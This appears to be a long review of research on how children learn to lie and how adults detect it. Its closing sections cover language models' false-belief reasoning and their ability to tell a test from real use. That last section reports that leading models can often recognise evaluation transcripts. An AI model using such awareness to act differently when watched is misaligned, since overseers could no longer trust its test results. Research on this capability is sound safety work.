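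### Teaching three-year-olds about other minds

In 2015, Xiao Pan Ding, Kang Lee and colleagues published an experiment on three-year-olds who did not yet deceive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* reports that each child chose a favourite sticker and could keep it only by winning ten sweets in a hiding game with two cups. An honest answer always gave the sweet to the experimenter. The researchers selected the 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds.

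The researchers then randomly assigned the children to one of two courses of six sessions, held every other day. One taught theory of mind. In a typical exercise, the adult showed the child a pencil box, asked what was in it, and revealed that it held something else. The child then had to work out what another person would expect to find. The other course taught reasoning about quantities. Because both groups spent six sessions with an adult, extra attention alone can't explain a difference between them.

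The children who had learned about beliefs improved on theory-of-mind tests, and the others did not. When both groups played the hiding game again, the trained children deceived the experimenter in about six rounds out of ten and the others in fewer than two, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The researchers repeated the game on six consecutive days. Both groups deceived more as the days went by, but the trained children continued to deceive more often than the others, and still did about a month later.

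Random assignment makes this much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but it is less clear what the training taught. False-belief questions also exercise inhibitory control, so six sessions of them might make it easier for children to point to an empty cup even if they have learned nothing new about beliefs. The control group's training in counting and comparing quantities doesn't give this practice. A control course built on the day–night task would have been more informative, because children would have practised giving a false answer without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

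The training may also have helped children use an understanding they already had. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) found that young preschoolers were better at giving someone a false belief in a cooperative task than in a competitive one, although they did equally well on tests of memory and executive function in both tasks. So a child who never misleads a rival may still be able to mislead someone under easier conditions.

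The experiment gives good evidence that the training helped children deceive, but it doesn't establish the radio article's conclusion that a basic theory of mind is a prerequisite for verbal deception. A theory of mind may help without being necessary. The untrained children began to deceive a little without improving on the tests, and mothers in Newton's study reported plenty of lies from children who failed every false-belief test.

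### Ten days of the same game

*Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018) is a later study by Ding and colleagues. It was microgenetic, meaning that the researchers observed the same children many times over a short period to watch a change as it happened. The children, who were just under three on average, played ten rounds of the hiding game a day for ten days without any teaching. They lost a treat every time they told the truth.

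Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better at lying too* reports results for three groups of children, which the researchers identified by how quickly the children changed tactics. The averages also imply roughly how large each group was.

| Group | Implied share of children | Deception on day 1 | In between | Deception on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | About a third | 35% | 100% from day 2 | 100% |
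| Intermediate | About two fifths | 0% | 67% on day 4, 100% on day 8 | 100% |
| Slow | About a quarter | 0% | Small gains | 41% |
| All | | 12% | 50% on day 2, 64% on day 4 | 84% |

On the first day the children told the truth in 88% of the rounds, so they were not guessing. Most changed their behaviour within days, too quickly for normal development to explain it. Gail Heyman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, who worked on the study, writes that once children discovered deception they used it consistently. The fastest learners had the highest scores for theory of mind and for the ability to keep from blurting out the truth.

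About 100 children started and a little over 80 finished, so the 84% figure is too high if children who kept losing were more likely to drop out. Even so, many children under three learned to win a game that Sodian's children consistently failed until about three and a half. Sodian's younger children may have failed partly because they had not found the winning move.

As in the windows task, though, children may have found the winning move without thinking about the opponent's beliefs. The link with theory-of-mind scores is some evidence against this, but children who score well on one test tend to score well on others. Bringing in a helpful partner on the eleventh day would be more revealing, because a child who had learned only to point to the empty cup would mislead the partner too.

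The day-by-day results also help in judging the size of the 2015 effect. The fairest comparison leaves out the fast group, because the children trained in 2015 had all been honest throughout their first session. On the second day, the remaining children deceived in about a quarter of the rounds, close to the rate among the untrained children in 2015 the second time they played. By the tenth day, they deceived in about three quarters. Repeated losing can therefore change children's behaviour at least as much as six lessons about beliefs, though it took several sessions.

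Another team's study, *Give and take* (2022), had less uniform results. It followed preschoolers through ten sessions of a competitive deception game and one later session. The children fell into a group who always deceived and a group who never did, and the deceivers again had higher theory-of-mind scores. The researchers also gave the children chances to share. Both groups shared very little, so generosity probably wasn't why some children kept letting the opponent win. The results suggest that losing teaches only some preschoolers to deceive, perhaps those who already have some of the necessary abilities.

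### Training in the other direction and at other ages

Deceiving may itself improve a child's understanding of minds. In the other experiment that Ding and colleagues published in 2018, children averaging 40 months old played a game in which they hid a treat in one hand and told an adult which hand to choose. University of Toronto's *Learning to lie has cognitive benefits* reports that the researchers taught half of the children to win by lying. After four days, these children did better than the others on tests of theory of mind and executive function.

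If both results hold up, the two abilities help each other. The trained children's lead a month later in the 2015 study may then be partly due to the practice they had at deceiving in the repeated games. That practice doesn't affect the difference in the first game after training.

*Deceptive behaviour in autism* describes an experiment that gives some support to the idea that theory of mind helps children deceive. Autistic children and adolescents improved at a deception game after training in first-order theory of mind. The comparison group received no training, so the improvement could have come partly from spending time with the trainers.

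In *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach to study polite lies among nine- and ten-year-olds in Shaoxing, China. Each child received a disappointing gift and had the chance to pretend to like it. The researchers excluded the 35 children who pretended at the start and trained some of the others to reason about more complicated mental states.

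The children trained for 40 minutes a week for four weeks. They read stories involving a misunderstanding, persuasion, a double bluff and a joke, and discussed what each character thought the other was thinking. They also wrote their own stories and practised verbs for mental states. Gao and colleagues left out a story about a white lie because it would have come close to teaching the behaviour they wanted to measure. The control group read and discussed stories about physical events.

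Two weeks after the last session, the trained children understood mental states better and were more likely to tell the polite lie. Six months later, neither advantage remained. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2023 training study in which children became more empathetic without telling more polite lies. This suggests that polite lying depends more on working out what the giver will think than on sharing the giver's feelings.

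This experiment provides weaker evidence than its random assignment suggests. All 32 trained children took their lessons together with one student teacher, and all 34 controls had lessons with another. If one teacher was warmer, or one group happened to talk about manners, the resulting difference would look like an effect of training. The researchers also dropped 14 children who missed part of the training or the later test, which could have left the groups mismatched. The controls did no story writing or verb exercises, so the groups also differed in language practice.

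Training in theory of mind can probably increase deception, at least for a while. The evidence is strongest for hiding games at around age three, and the experiments provide little evidence about denials. Deciding whether to admit to peeking is a different problem from working out how to win a hiding game.

### Stories about honesty

Adults often use moral stories to discourage children from lying. In 2014, Kang Lee, Victoria Talwar and colleagues tested several classic stories with 268 children aged three to seven. After each child had a chance to peek, but before asking about it, the experimenter read the child a story. "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", in which the boy confesses and his father praises him, reduced lying, but "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer, did not. When the researchers rewrote the Washington story to emphasize the bad consequences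 of lying, it no longer reduced lying.

Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, repeated much of this with 160 Chinese children aged seven to eleven. The target toy was a dancing cactus that played songs. Before asking about peeking, the experimenter read each child one of three stories, chosen at random. The control story was "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying.

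Their paper gives two different honesty rates for the control group, 42.6% in one comparison and 28.1% in the other. The reported statistical tests make it possible to work out which is right. Both tests fit the following counts, which also add up to the full sample:

| Story | Children who behaved honestly | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Tortoise and the Hare | 23 of 54 | 43% |
| The Boy Who Cried Wolf | 30 of 53 | 57% |
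| George Washington and the Cherry Tree | 42 of 53 | 79% |

Children who heard the Washington story were clearly more honest. The wolf story had no statistically significant effect, but the groups were so small that its true effect could be anything from a slight fall in honesty to a rise of about 30 percentage points.

The honesty rates include children who did not peek and truthfully said so. The children heard the stories after their chance to peek, so the stories could not affect whether they did. If the Washington group happened to include more children who did not peek, its rate would be too high. Comparing only the children who peeked would remove this problem.

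The experimenter also matched her request to the story, asking some children to tell the truth "just like George Washington" and telling others that she didn't want them to be like the boy who cried wolf. Some of the effect may come from this wording. A seven-year-old who has just heard that a famous man won praise for confessing has good reason to think the experimenter will praise a confession too.

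That would be a change in what the child expects to happen, not necessarily a stronger belief that lying is wrong. A second experiment by Liang and colleagues supports this interpretation. They tested whether the story itself or its message about good consequences made the difference, and concluded it was the message.

Liang and colleagues report that the Washington story helped children aged seven to ten but not eleven-year-olds. They connect this with theories of moral development in which younger children care about punishment and praise, while older ones rely more on their own standards. But only 24 children were eleven, about eight for each story, so the study could have missed a large effect at that age. Under the same theories, seven- and eight-year-olds obey mainly to avoid punishment, so one would expect the wolf story to have a strong effect on them.

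Other research is less encouraging. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which stories about admitting mistakes made no significant difference to children's deception, whether the consequences were good or bad, and another in which stories combining good and bad consequences worked. The evidence for praising honesty comes mainly from tests of the Washington story in which the experimenter questions children minutes later.

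### Promises, adult lies and punishment

Before answering, every child in the 2025 experiment agreed to an adult's request to tell the truth. More than half of those who had heard about the tortoise then lied, so agreeing to such a request evidently does not reliably keep a child from lying.

An explicit promise seems to have a larger effect. In three experiments published in 2002, Talwar, Lee and colleagues tested children aged three to seven, partly to find out whether courts are right to ask child witnesses about lying and have them promise to tell the truth. Promising reduced lying about a misdeed. Angela Evans and Lee later reported that promising also made eight- to sixteen-year-olds more honest after they had peeked at test answers. Children who promise have to say something about their next answer, which may make it harder for them to treat the question as routine.

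Adults can also undermine honesty by example. Chelsea Hays and Leslie Carver tested 186 children aged three to seven in an experiment published in 2014. The experimenter told about half of them there was a big bowl of sweets in the next room, then admitted she had made this up to get them to come and play. All the children then took a peeking test.

Among five- to seven-year-olds who had not heard the lie, about 60% peeked, and about 60% of the peekers denied it. Among those the experimenter had lied to, nearly 80% peeked, and nearly 90% of the peekers denied it. The share of all five- to seven-year-olds who peeked and then lied about it was therefore roughly 36% in the first group and about 70% in the second. The experimenter's lie made no detectable difference to three- and four-year-olds.

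The older children may have copied the adult, or decided that they didn't owe the truth to someone who had lied to them. They may also have concluded that she didn't take rules seriously, which would also explain why they peeked more. In each case, they had to recognise that she had lied and draw a conclusion about her from it. Younger children may not do this, or may not connect the lie with a question about a toy several minutes later.

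Punishment is harder to study by experiment because researchers cannot assign children to be beaten. Talwar and Lee (2011) instead compared two schools in West Africa, one that used corporal punishment and one with milder discipline. They gave a peeking test to 84 children aged three and four. Most children at both schools peeked. At the punitive school, most of the peekers lied about it, compared with significantly fewer at the other school. The liars at the punitive school were also better at keeping their lies consistent when the experimenter asked follow-up questions.

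This comparison was not randomised, so families who choose a strict school may also treat children differently at home, and the children may have differed before they enrolled. But the result is consistent with the idea that children who face a painful penalty have more reason to deny a misdeed and get more practice at denying it well. If so, adults can affect how well children lie as well as how willing they are to lie, and harsh discipline may make children better at lying at an age when most give themselves away.

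Quartz mentions research in which children told more lies to protect themselves if their parents had taught them that lying is sometimes acceptable than if their parents had taught them that it never is. Parents who teach that lying is never acceptable probably differ from other parents in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with promises.

### Calling lies bad and telling them

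In the 2002 experiments, most children aged three to seven could tell lies from truths and knew that they ought to tell the truth. Many of them still lied to hide that they had peeked, so children do not lie only because nobody has told them it is wrong.

Kang and colleagues also asked Chinese four- and five-year-olds to judge lies and predict their own behaviour. The five-year-olds were better at recognising false statements, judged lying more harshly, and were less likely to predict that they would lie, but they did not lie less than the four-year-olds. When only the child stood to gain, children's predictions were not significantly related to whether they lied. When the partner gained too, children who predicted that they would lie were more likely to do so.

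Kang and colleagues call judging lies and telling them "two independent aspects", which is a little too strong. Children may have been less candid about selfish lies than about lies that helped both players. If so, their predictions would not match their behaviour even if their real views influenced it. Talwar and Lee's 2008 peeking experiment did find some relation between lying and moral evaluations. A link is also hard to detect if nearly every child says that lying is bad.

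Children can condemn lying in general without applying the rule to themselves when they are caught. They have just broken a rule about the toy, which they probably knew perfectly well. Promises may work because they lead children to apply the general rule to a specific answer. The permission experiments described earlier may show the same effect, since children deceived slightly less after an adult had mentioned that wrong answers are usually bad.

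### When moral teaching begins to matter

Adults usually start teaching honesty before children clearly lie, and well before they lie skilfully. Children of three or four can often say that lying is wrong. There is little evidence on whether two-year-olds think so too, because they can't reliably answer questions about right and wrong. At about three or four, children also begin to make more false denials than mistakes alone would explain. They usually learn to keep a lie consistent several years later.

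Knowing the rule against lying does not seem to prevent children from learning to deceive. The children in the ten-day game were at an age when many parents have begun to discourage lying, yet most of them began to deceive within days once it benefited them. But a game is a mild test of morals, and some children may have thought it fair to mislead the experimenter.

The effect of what adults say and do seems to grow with age, at least at first. An adult's lie made no detectable difference at three and four but a large one at five to seven. An adult's example may sway a child's decision to lie only once the child can lie fairly easily. The difference can't be because the younger children were already lying as much as possible, since most experiments leave plenty of room for lying to increase at three and four. The 2014 story experiment doesn't show whether the Washington story works at three,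 because its main result combines children from three to seven. The same story raised honesty considerably among seven- to ten-year-olds. The school comparison is the main sign that adults can strongly affect lying at three and four, but it is the only one of these comparisons in which researchers had no control over who received which treatment.

These effects are hard to compare with the effects of training, because researchers measured them over different periods. Ding and colleagues still found more deception a month after their lessons, and Gao and colleagues tested children again after six months. The experiments with stories, promises and adult lies tested children within minutes. A single session can't show parents how years of such remarks affect a child's honesty.

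None of these experiments has varied the order in which children are taught about honesty and theory of mind. Researchers could recruit three-year-olds who do not yet deceive, give half of them a course on honesty followed by training in theory of mind, and give the other half the same two courses in reverse order. If early moral teaching has a special influence, the children who began with honesty should lie less a year later, even though both groups were taught the same things.

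## Whether adults can tell when a child is lying

Adults can correct a lie only if they notice it. Those who only watch a child answer a question do little better than guessing at whether the child is lying, although many people assume that young children's lies are easy to notice. Adults do much better if they can ask the child something only a liar would know, or if they already know what happened.

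### Judging from a recording

In a typical experiment, adults watch short videos of children they have never met and decide whether each child is telling the truth. The researchers know who lied, for instance because a hidden camera filmed the child peeking at a toy. *Detecting Deception in Children* (Gongola, 2016) combined 45 experiments of this kind, with 7,893 adults and 1,858 children aged 3 to 15. In most of them, the lying children described something that had not happened to them, such as a visit to a museum. Thirteen included only false denials.

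The adults were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 59.7% of true statements but only 49.4% of lies. Psychologists call this pattern a truth bias, because adults who are unsure tend to believe the child.

Gongola, Nicholas Scurich and Jodi Quas published a revised version in 2017. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* reports that, in this version, adults correctly identified 63.8% of truths and 47.5% of lies, with overall accuracy almost unchanged. The truth bias is larger than in the earlier version, but adults are no better at telling truths from lies.

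Suppose an adult hears 100 lies and 100 true statements from children. Based on the 2016 figures, the adult would judge about 49 of the lies and 40 of the true statements to be lies. About 55% of these accusations (49 of 89) would be correct. With the 2017 figures, 57% would be correct.

Outside the laboratory, lies are probably much less common than true statements. If only 10 statements in 100 were lies, the same adult would catch five of them and wrongly accuse 36 honest children, so an accusation would be right about 12% of the time. An adult who expected few lies would probably accuse less often, which would mean fewer false accusations but more missed lies.

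Professionals such as teachers, social workers and police officers were right 56% of the time, only slightly more often than other adults (54%). Adults' confidence in their judgments was barely related to whether they were right, with a correlation of .07. Whether children had made up their own lies or been coached by an adult made no significant difference to accuracy.

These averages combine very different experiments, in which overall accuracy ranged from 32% to 68%. Many of the recordings lasted less than a minute and contained only answers to yes-or-no questions. The adults usually could not see how the child behaved when telling the truth. The results therefore measure how well adults judge a stranger's child from a brief clip, which is harder in several ways than judging a child they know.

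### Younger and older children

Adults often misjudge whether a child is lying, even when the child is very young. Gongola found that adults were correct about 60% of the time with children aged three to five, 57% with those aged six to nine, and 52% with those aged ten to fifteen. The overall effect of age was not statistically significant, however, and only five experiments compared all three groups.

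Warren, Bakhtiar and colleagues (2015), in *Adults’ Detection of Deception in Children*, found a clearer advantage with young children. They interviewed 96 children aged 5 to 14 about an injury that had needed emergency treatment. Half of the children described a real injury and half made one up. In each group, half had practised their account with a parent over the previous four days. The researchers then gave the transcripts to 1,074 university students.

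The students detected the lies of five- to seven-year-olds more often than chance, even when a parent had coached the child. They tended to believe coached eight- to ten-year-olds whether or not the children were telling the truth. Coaching made the oldest children's lies harder to detect. In an earlier experiment by the same team, reported in *Detecting children's lies* (Warren, Dodd and colleagues, 2012), 514 students judged accounts by children aged 8 to 14 and believed 74% of the coached lies.

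So it is partly true that younger children are easier to catch lying, at least when they have to invent a whole story. The students in these experiments never saw or heard the children, so they must have detected the younger children's lies from the words alone. A child who denies looking at a toy gives an adult far fewer words to judge.

### Parents judging their own children

Most adults in these experiments did not know the children. Gongola said in Live Science's *Adults Usually Can't Catch Kids in a Lie* that the results might be different for adults who did. Parents have heard their child tell the truth thousands of times and might notice when something is different.

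In 2015, Victoria Talwar, Sarah-Jane Renaud and Lauryn Conway used a peeking test to study whether 250 mothers could tell when their own children were lying. According to Gongola, nearly every mother whose child told the truth believed it. That is weak evidence of skill, because a mother who believes everything her child says will always be right about an honest child. Judging the mothers' skill also requires knowing whether they believed the lies.

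A book extract published by VPM (2009) describes earlier tests in Talwar's laboratory, in which parents watched a recording of their own child and did only slightly better than chance at telling whether the child was lying. When Renaud telephoned parents to arrange the sessions, they all believed that their children would not lie. Most children over three who peek lie about it, so many of these parents were wrong.

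*Can parents detect 8- to 16-year-olds' lies?* (Evans, Bender and Lee, 2016) tested how well parents and other adults could tell when children were lying. According to Pacific Standard's *Parents Can't Tell When Their Kids Are Lying*, 80 parents judged their own children, while 72 other parents and 79 students without children judged other people's. No group did significantly better than chance, though all were highly confident. Parents judging their own children were significantly worse at detecting lies than the other groups and had a stronger bias toward believing the child.

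This trust may make parents right more often at home than in the experiment. If a child tells the truth nine times out of ten, a parent who always believes the child will be right 90% of the time but will never catch a lie. In the experiment, knowing a child well did not help parents see or hear when the child was lying. The children were at least eight, so parents of preschoolers might do better.

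### Open and closed questions

Children might give more away when they have to describe what happened than when they only have to say "no". Domagalski, Gongola and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting children's true and false denials of wrongdoing*, tested this with recordings of four- to seven-year-olds who had played with a man they did not know. In some sessions, two toys broke and the man asked the child to keep it secret. An interviewer then asked the child to "tell me everything that happened", and later closed questions such as "Did the airplane break?"

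The researchers chose four children who had not mentioned any breakage in either part of the interview. Two were hiding broken toys and two had nothing to hide. Of the 285 adults in the first experiment, some watched the children answer the open questions and others watched them answer the closed ones.

The kind of question made no significant difference to accuracy. Overall, adults recognised 62% of the true denials and 43% of the false ones. In a second experiment, the researchers told 410 adults that two of the four children were lying. This removed the truth bias, but the adults' accuracy was still close to chance. They caught more of the liars and also disbelieved more of the honest children.

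Parents did better than other adults in the first experiment (56% compared with 48%) but had no advantage in the second. If being a parent helps, the effect is too small or unreliable to show up consistently.

The results depend heavily on the two lying children. The researchers wanted to show the same children answering both kinds of question, so they had to choose children who kept the secret throughout, and these were probably unusually good at it. The children could also give longer answers without inventing anything, by describing the toys they had played with and leaving out the breakage.

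### Asking what the toy is

In a peeking test, a better way for the experimenter to catch a liar is to ask what the toy is and listen for semantic leakage, where a child who has denied peeking gives an answer that suggests they looked.

In McGill University's *Reporter*, Trum gives the example of a child who denies looking at the toy but then says it is "a red doggie". When asked how they know, the child answers, "Because I saw it!"

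Talwar and Lee's 2002 experiment compared children aged three to seven, using a toy of Barney, a purple dinosaur from a children's television programme. Neuroscience News' *Why Do Kids Lie, and Is It Normal?* reports that liars aged three to five kept a straight face surprisingly well but typically named Barney when asked about the toy. Among liars aged six and seven, about half named him and the rest pretended not to know. Evans and Lee found similar results with younger children, with 76% of their two- and three-year-old liars naming the toy.

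Children therefore seem to be around seven or older before most can pretend not to know, several years after most children who peek begin to deny it. In between, many children can lie, but an adult can expose the lie with one question.

Researchers link the ability to feign ignorance to inhibitory control and an understanding of second-order false beliefs. Some older children instead name the toy and then invent an innocent reason for knowing what it is. This takes more planning, and the explanation can be wrong.

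Some of the easiest lies to catch may be easy because the child was never seriously trying to mislead anyone. The child who names the toy and says "Because I saw it!" seems to be making no effort to hide anything. The earlier "no" may have been a wish or a careless answer, as Ahern and colleagues and the Polish researchers argue about very young children.

### Comparing the two methods

Talwar and Lee also tested both methods on the same children. Adults who watched videos of the children's denials could not reliably tell the liars from the truthful children by their expressions and behaviour. But when adults considered what the children said next, they could identify most of the liars.

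A rough calculation shows how much more useful the question about the toy is. It assumes that 5% of honest children guess the toy correctly, but the true figure will depend on how familiar the toy is and what clues the child has. The last two columns show how often a child who gives each sign would be lying, depending on how common lies are.

| Sign | Liars who give it | Honest children who give it | Correct if half are lying | Correct if one in ten is lying |
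|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult watching a recording thinks the child is lying | 49% | 40% | 55% | 12% |
| A child under four names the toy | 76% | 5% | 94% | 63% |
| A child of six or seven names the toy | 50% | 5% | 91% | 53% |

An adult who relies on the toy question will miss more lies as children get older, because fewer liars name the toy. But naming it is still good evidence that a child of six or seven peeked. A child who doesn't name it may be honest, may be lying well, or may not have seen the toy properly. In the Polish experiment, most of the children who admitted peeking could not name the toy.

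### Why a child's manner is a poor guide

People often expect liars to look away, fidget and seem nervous, but young children often do these things whether or not they are lying. Warren and colleagues describe a 2004 comparison by Aldert Vrij and colleagues in which five- and six-year-olds moved nearly twice as much as adults. An observer who takes fidgeting as a sign of lying will therefore suspect many honest children.

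Research on lies told by adults also suggests that seeing the speaker helps little. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people were about as accurate at judging lies from a sound recording or a transcript as from a video with sound. They did worse with silent video.

One experiment gives more reason to think that a child's manner can reveal a lie. Gadea, Aliño and colleagues (2015), in *Deceit and facial expression in children*, asked children to make up stories, and adults classified 66.5% of the videos correctly. The researchers had chosen videos in which even the false stories sounded reasonable, so they concluded that the adults must have used something besides the words. But the 104 adults saw only four children, all girls. If one or two of them were bad at hiding a lie, the result would be weak evidence about children in general.

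Gadea and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which adults became better than chance at detecting lies about peeking if the children had first discussed the morality of lying or promised to be honest. Perhaps a child who has just made a promise finds it harder to lie calmly. If so, promises may both discourage some lies and make others easier to spot.

### When questions help

Asking more questions does not help if the adult has no way to check the answers. In a 2006 experiment by Talwar and colleagues, children aged four to seven described an event, such as a fishing trip, after discussing it with their parents several times. Some of the events had never happened. Adults believed 72.5% of the children and were right only 51% of the time. According to Domagalski and colleagues, mock jurors who also saw a cross-examination became less trusting but were still poor at telling true stories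 from false ones. They had no other way of knowing what had happened, so a consistent false story could sound as believable as a true one.

Knowing the facts makes a contradiction easier to spot. Warren and colleagues report that adults in a 1999 experiment by Tye and colleagues reached 72% accuracy after watching a video of how the event was supposed to have gone. This figure is uncertain because Gongola's meta-analysis includes two experiments from the same 1999 paper and gives no overall accuracy above 68%. The 72% may apply to only some of the judgements.

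Preparation can make it harder for adults to tell whether a child is lying. In an experiment by Leif Strömwall and colleagues, adults judged 55% of statements correctly when the children had no time to prepare, and 47.6% when they did. Vrij's team found the same problem with criteria-based content analysis, in which trained assessors look for features that are common in true accounts. Children who lied without preparation scored lower than those who told the truth. But when the researchers taught children what the assessors would look for, the liars' scores were no longer distinguishable from those of honest children. The coaching did not work with five- and six-year-olds.

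Young children also vary in how well they stick to a story an adult has given them. Tate, Warren and Hess (1992) coached 20 children aged two and a half to eight to say they had played with a toy, and only seven kept up the lie for a whole conversation. In 2008, however, Thomas Lyon and colleagues found that coached four- to seven-year-olds could describe playing with a toy house they had never touched. In both experiments, older children were better at sustaining the lie.

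Some questions prompt children to confess. In another experiment with broken toys, by Quas, Stolzenberg and Lyon (2018), fewer than half of the four- to seven-year-olds whose toys broke mentioned it when the interviewer asked open questions. About 80% had done so by the time she had asked directly whether something bad had happened. An adult who took silence as proof of innocence would still have been wrong about the remaining fifth.

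Physical evidence can show that a child is lying even if the child doesn't confess. A parent who has already counted the biscuits will know that some are missing, however calmly the child denies it. The child then needs an explanation that fits the evidence, as in the cup experiments described earlier.

### Lies at home

No one knows how many of their children's lies parents catch in ordinary life. Unlike the adults in video experiments, parents may have seen what happened, or they can check a child's story with a sibling and ask about it again later. The mother of the girl with the toy spider, for example, had been with her all day.

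Parents can also miss lies because they trust their own children more than other people do and can't check most of what a child tells them. A parent may easily expose a lie about a broken biscuit tin but never suspect one about what happened at nursery.

The lies that Wilson, Smith and Ross recorded in family homes did not usually succeed, but observers probably miss many of the same skilful lies that parents miss. If a child tells ten lies, the observers notice four, and the parent catches three of those four and no others, the parent will seem to catch 75% of the lies when the real figure is 30%.

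Researchers could avoid this problem by adapting the peeking test for use at home. With the family's agreement, a camera could record whether a child takes a forbidden treat on a day the parents do not know about in advance. The parents would then question the child in their usual way and say whether they believed the child. Comparing the parents' judgments with the recordings would show how often they caught a lie and how often they wrongly accused a child.

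## What language models can do before value training

The contrast between children and language models depends on the claim that a model can represent its evaluators before developers train it to be honest. Many of the best-known experiments on this subject tested finished models, whose abilities could have come from any stage of training.

Tests of base models and of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, are more informative. Much of this research uses OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage. After pretraining, the developers train OLMo 3 to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and finally reward it for answers that pass a check (reinforcement learning). These later stages teach skills as well as values, so an ability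 that appears after pretraining may still come before a model has learned much about honesty.

The claim also covers three separate abilities. The evidence is good that base models can work out what someone believes, weaker that they can tell a test from ordinary use, and weakest that they can adjust their behaviour to what a judge will reward.

### False-belief tests

The best-known early results came from finished models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty newly written false-belief tasks and that it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make a model fail. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. GPT-3.5 solved this version, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, the model failed to recognise that the character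 could see the popcorn.

Researchers have since tested many base models. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 192 passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, in front of the first character or while they are away. Each passage stops just before naming where the first character will look. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two places. This method suits base models, which continue text and have not been trained to answer questions.

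Of the 41 base and instruction-tuned models tested, 14 (34%) responded to what the character had seen. OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reached the highest accuracy, 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. Its base version did as well as the versions with further training. Across the whole sample, larger models were more accurate, but instruction tuning made no clear difference. This and the OLMo 2 result suggest that most of the ability comes from pretraining.

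In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the same passages to OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining. The models' scores depended heavily on whether the last sentence described where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character "goes to get" it.

| Parameters | Character was away, "goes to get" | Character was away, "thinks" | Character watched, "goes to get" | Character watched, "thinks" |
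|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

*Share of passages for which each base model chose the correct place.*

When the sentence contained "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model nearly always chose the object's old place, even if the character had watched it move. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake with the transparent bag. Preschoolers who fail the standard test make the opposite mistake and name the place where the object really is. Trott and colleagues found that adults have a milder version of the models' bias, probably because saying that someone "thinks" something suggests that it isn't true.

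The bias does not explain all the results. With "goes to get", the 32-billion model chose the old place in 83% of passages when the character had been away, but in only 25% when the character had watched. This 58-point difference must come from whether the character was present in the story. The difference was 44 points for the 13-billion model, and only 4 and 2 points for the smaller ones. The larger base models therefore track what a character knows to some extent, although a single word can override this.

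The ability to pass false-belief tests takes much longer to appear than grammar. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, OLMo 2 scored over 80% on a grammar test after training on 0.05% of its pretraining text, but needed 12.5% to beat chance on a false-belief test. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, also found that this ability appeared late in pretraining, and only in models that were large enough and trained on enough text. Pythia models of similar size, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance.

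Rivière and colleagues also found two reasons for caution. They consider the best test of the ability to be cases where the character had been away and the text did not say "thinks". Later training considerably improved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers in these cases, so pretraining was not the only source of the ability. When they asked about the character who had moved the object and always knew where it was, the model's answers changed depending on what the *other* character had seen. This suggests that the model was not properly separating what the two characters knew.

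*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports better results with shorter stories. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must complete "Carol thinks the cup is". The researchers varied the order of events so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task reliably, but three with 3 billion did not. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both finished models, made no errors. These stories are easier than the others because they state explicitly who saw what.

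Steele and colleagues then changed the internal activity of several 7-billion-parameter models, most of them base models. While a model processed a story in which Anna believes a cup is blue, they replaced a small part of its activity with the corresponding part from a story about a red cup, and its answer changed from blue to red. A different part determined whether the model answered with Anna's belief or the cup's real colour. The models therefore had separate mechanisms for what is true and what someone believes, which is hard to explain as a shortcut for passing one kind of test.

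Second-order belief, which psychologists connect with keeping a lie consistent, is a harder test. Steele and colleagues told a 3-billion-parameter model that Ben thinks a cup is blue and that Anna knows it is red, then asked what colour Anna thinks Ben thinks it is. The model answered correctly 28% of the time, worse than guessing between the two colours. It scored 94% when the story mentioned only one colour, presumably by copying it. The researchers describe their second-order results for larger models as preliminary.

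### Telling a test from ordinary use

A model that can follow Carol's beliefs about a cup may still not recognise that its own answers are being judged. Researchers usually study this second ability, evaluation awareness, by showing a model a record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 records and nine leading models. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records in which a model had carried out tasks.

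Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests and with questions chosen to suit each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The models relied partly on an irrelevant cue, since every model that judged the conversations found those written by Claude models more like real use. These leading models were finished products, so their scores don't show when the ability appeared.

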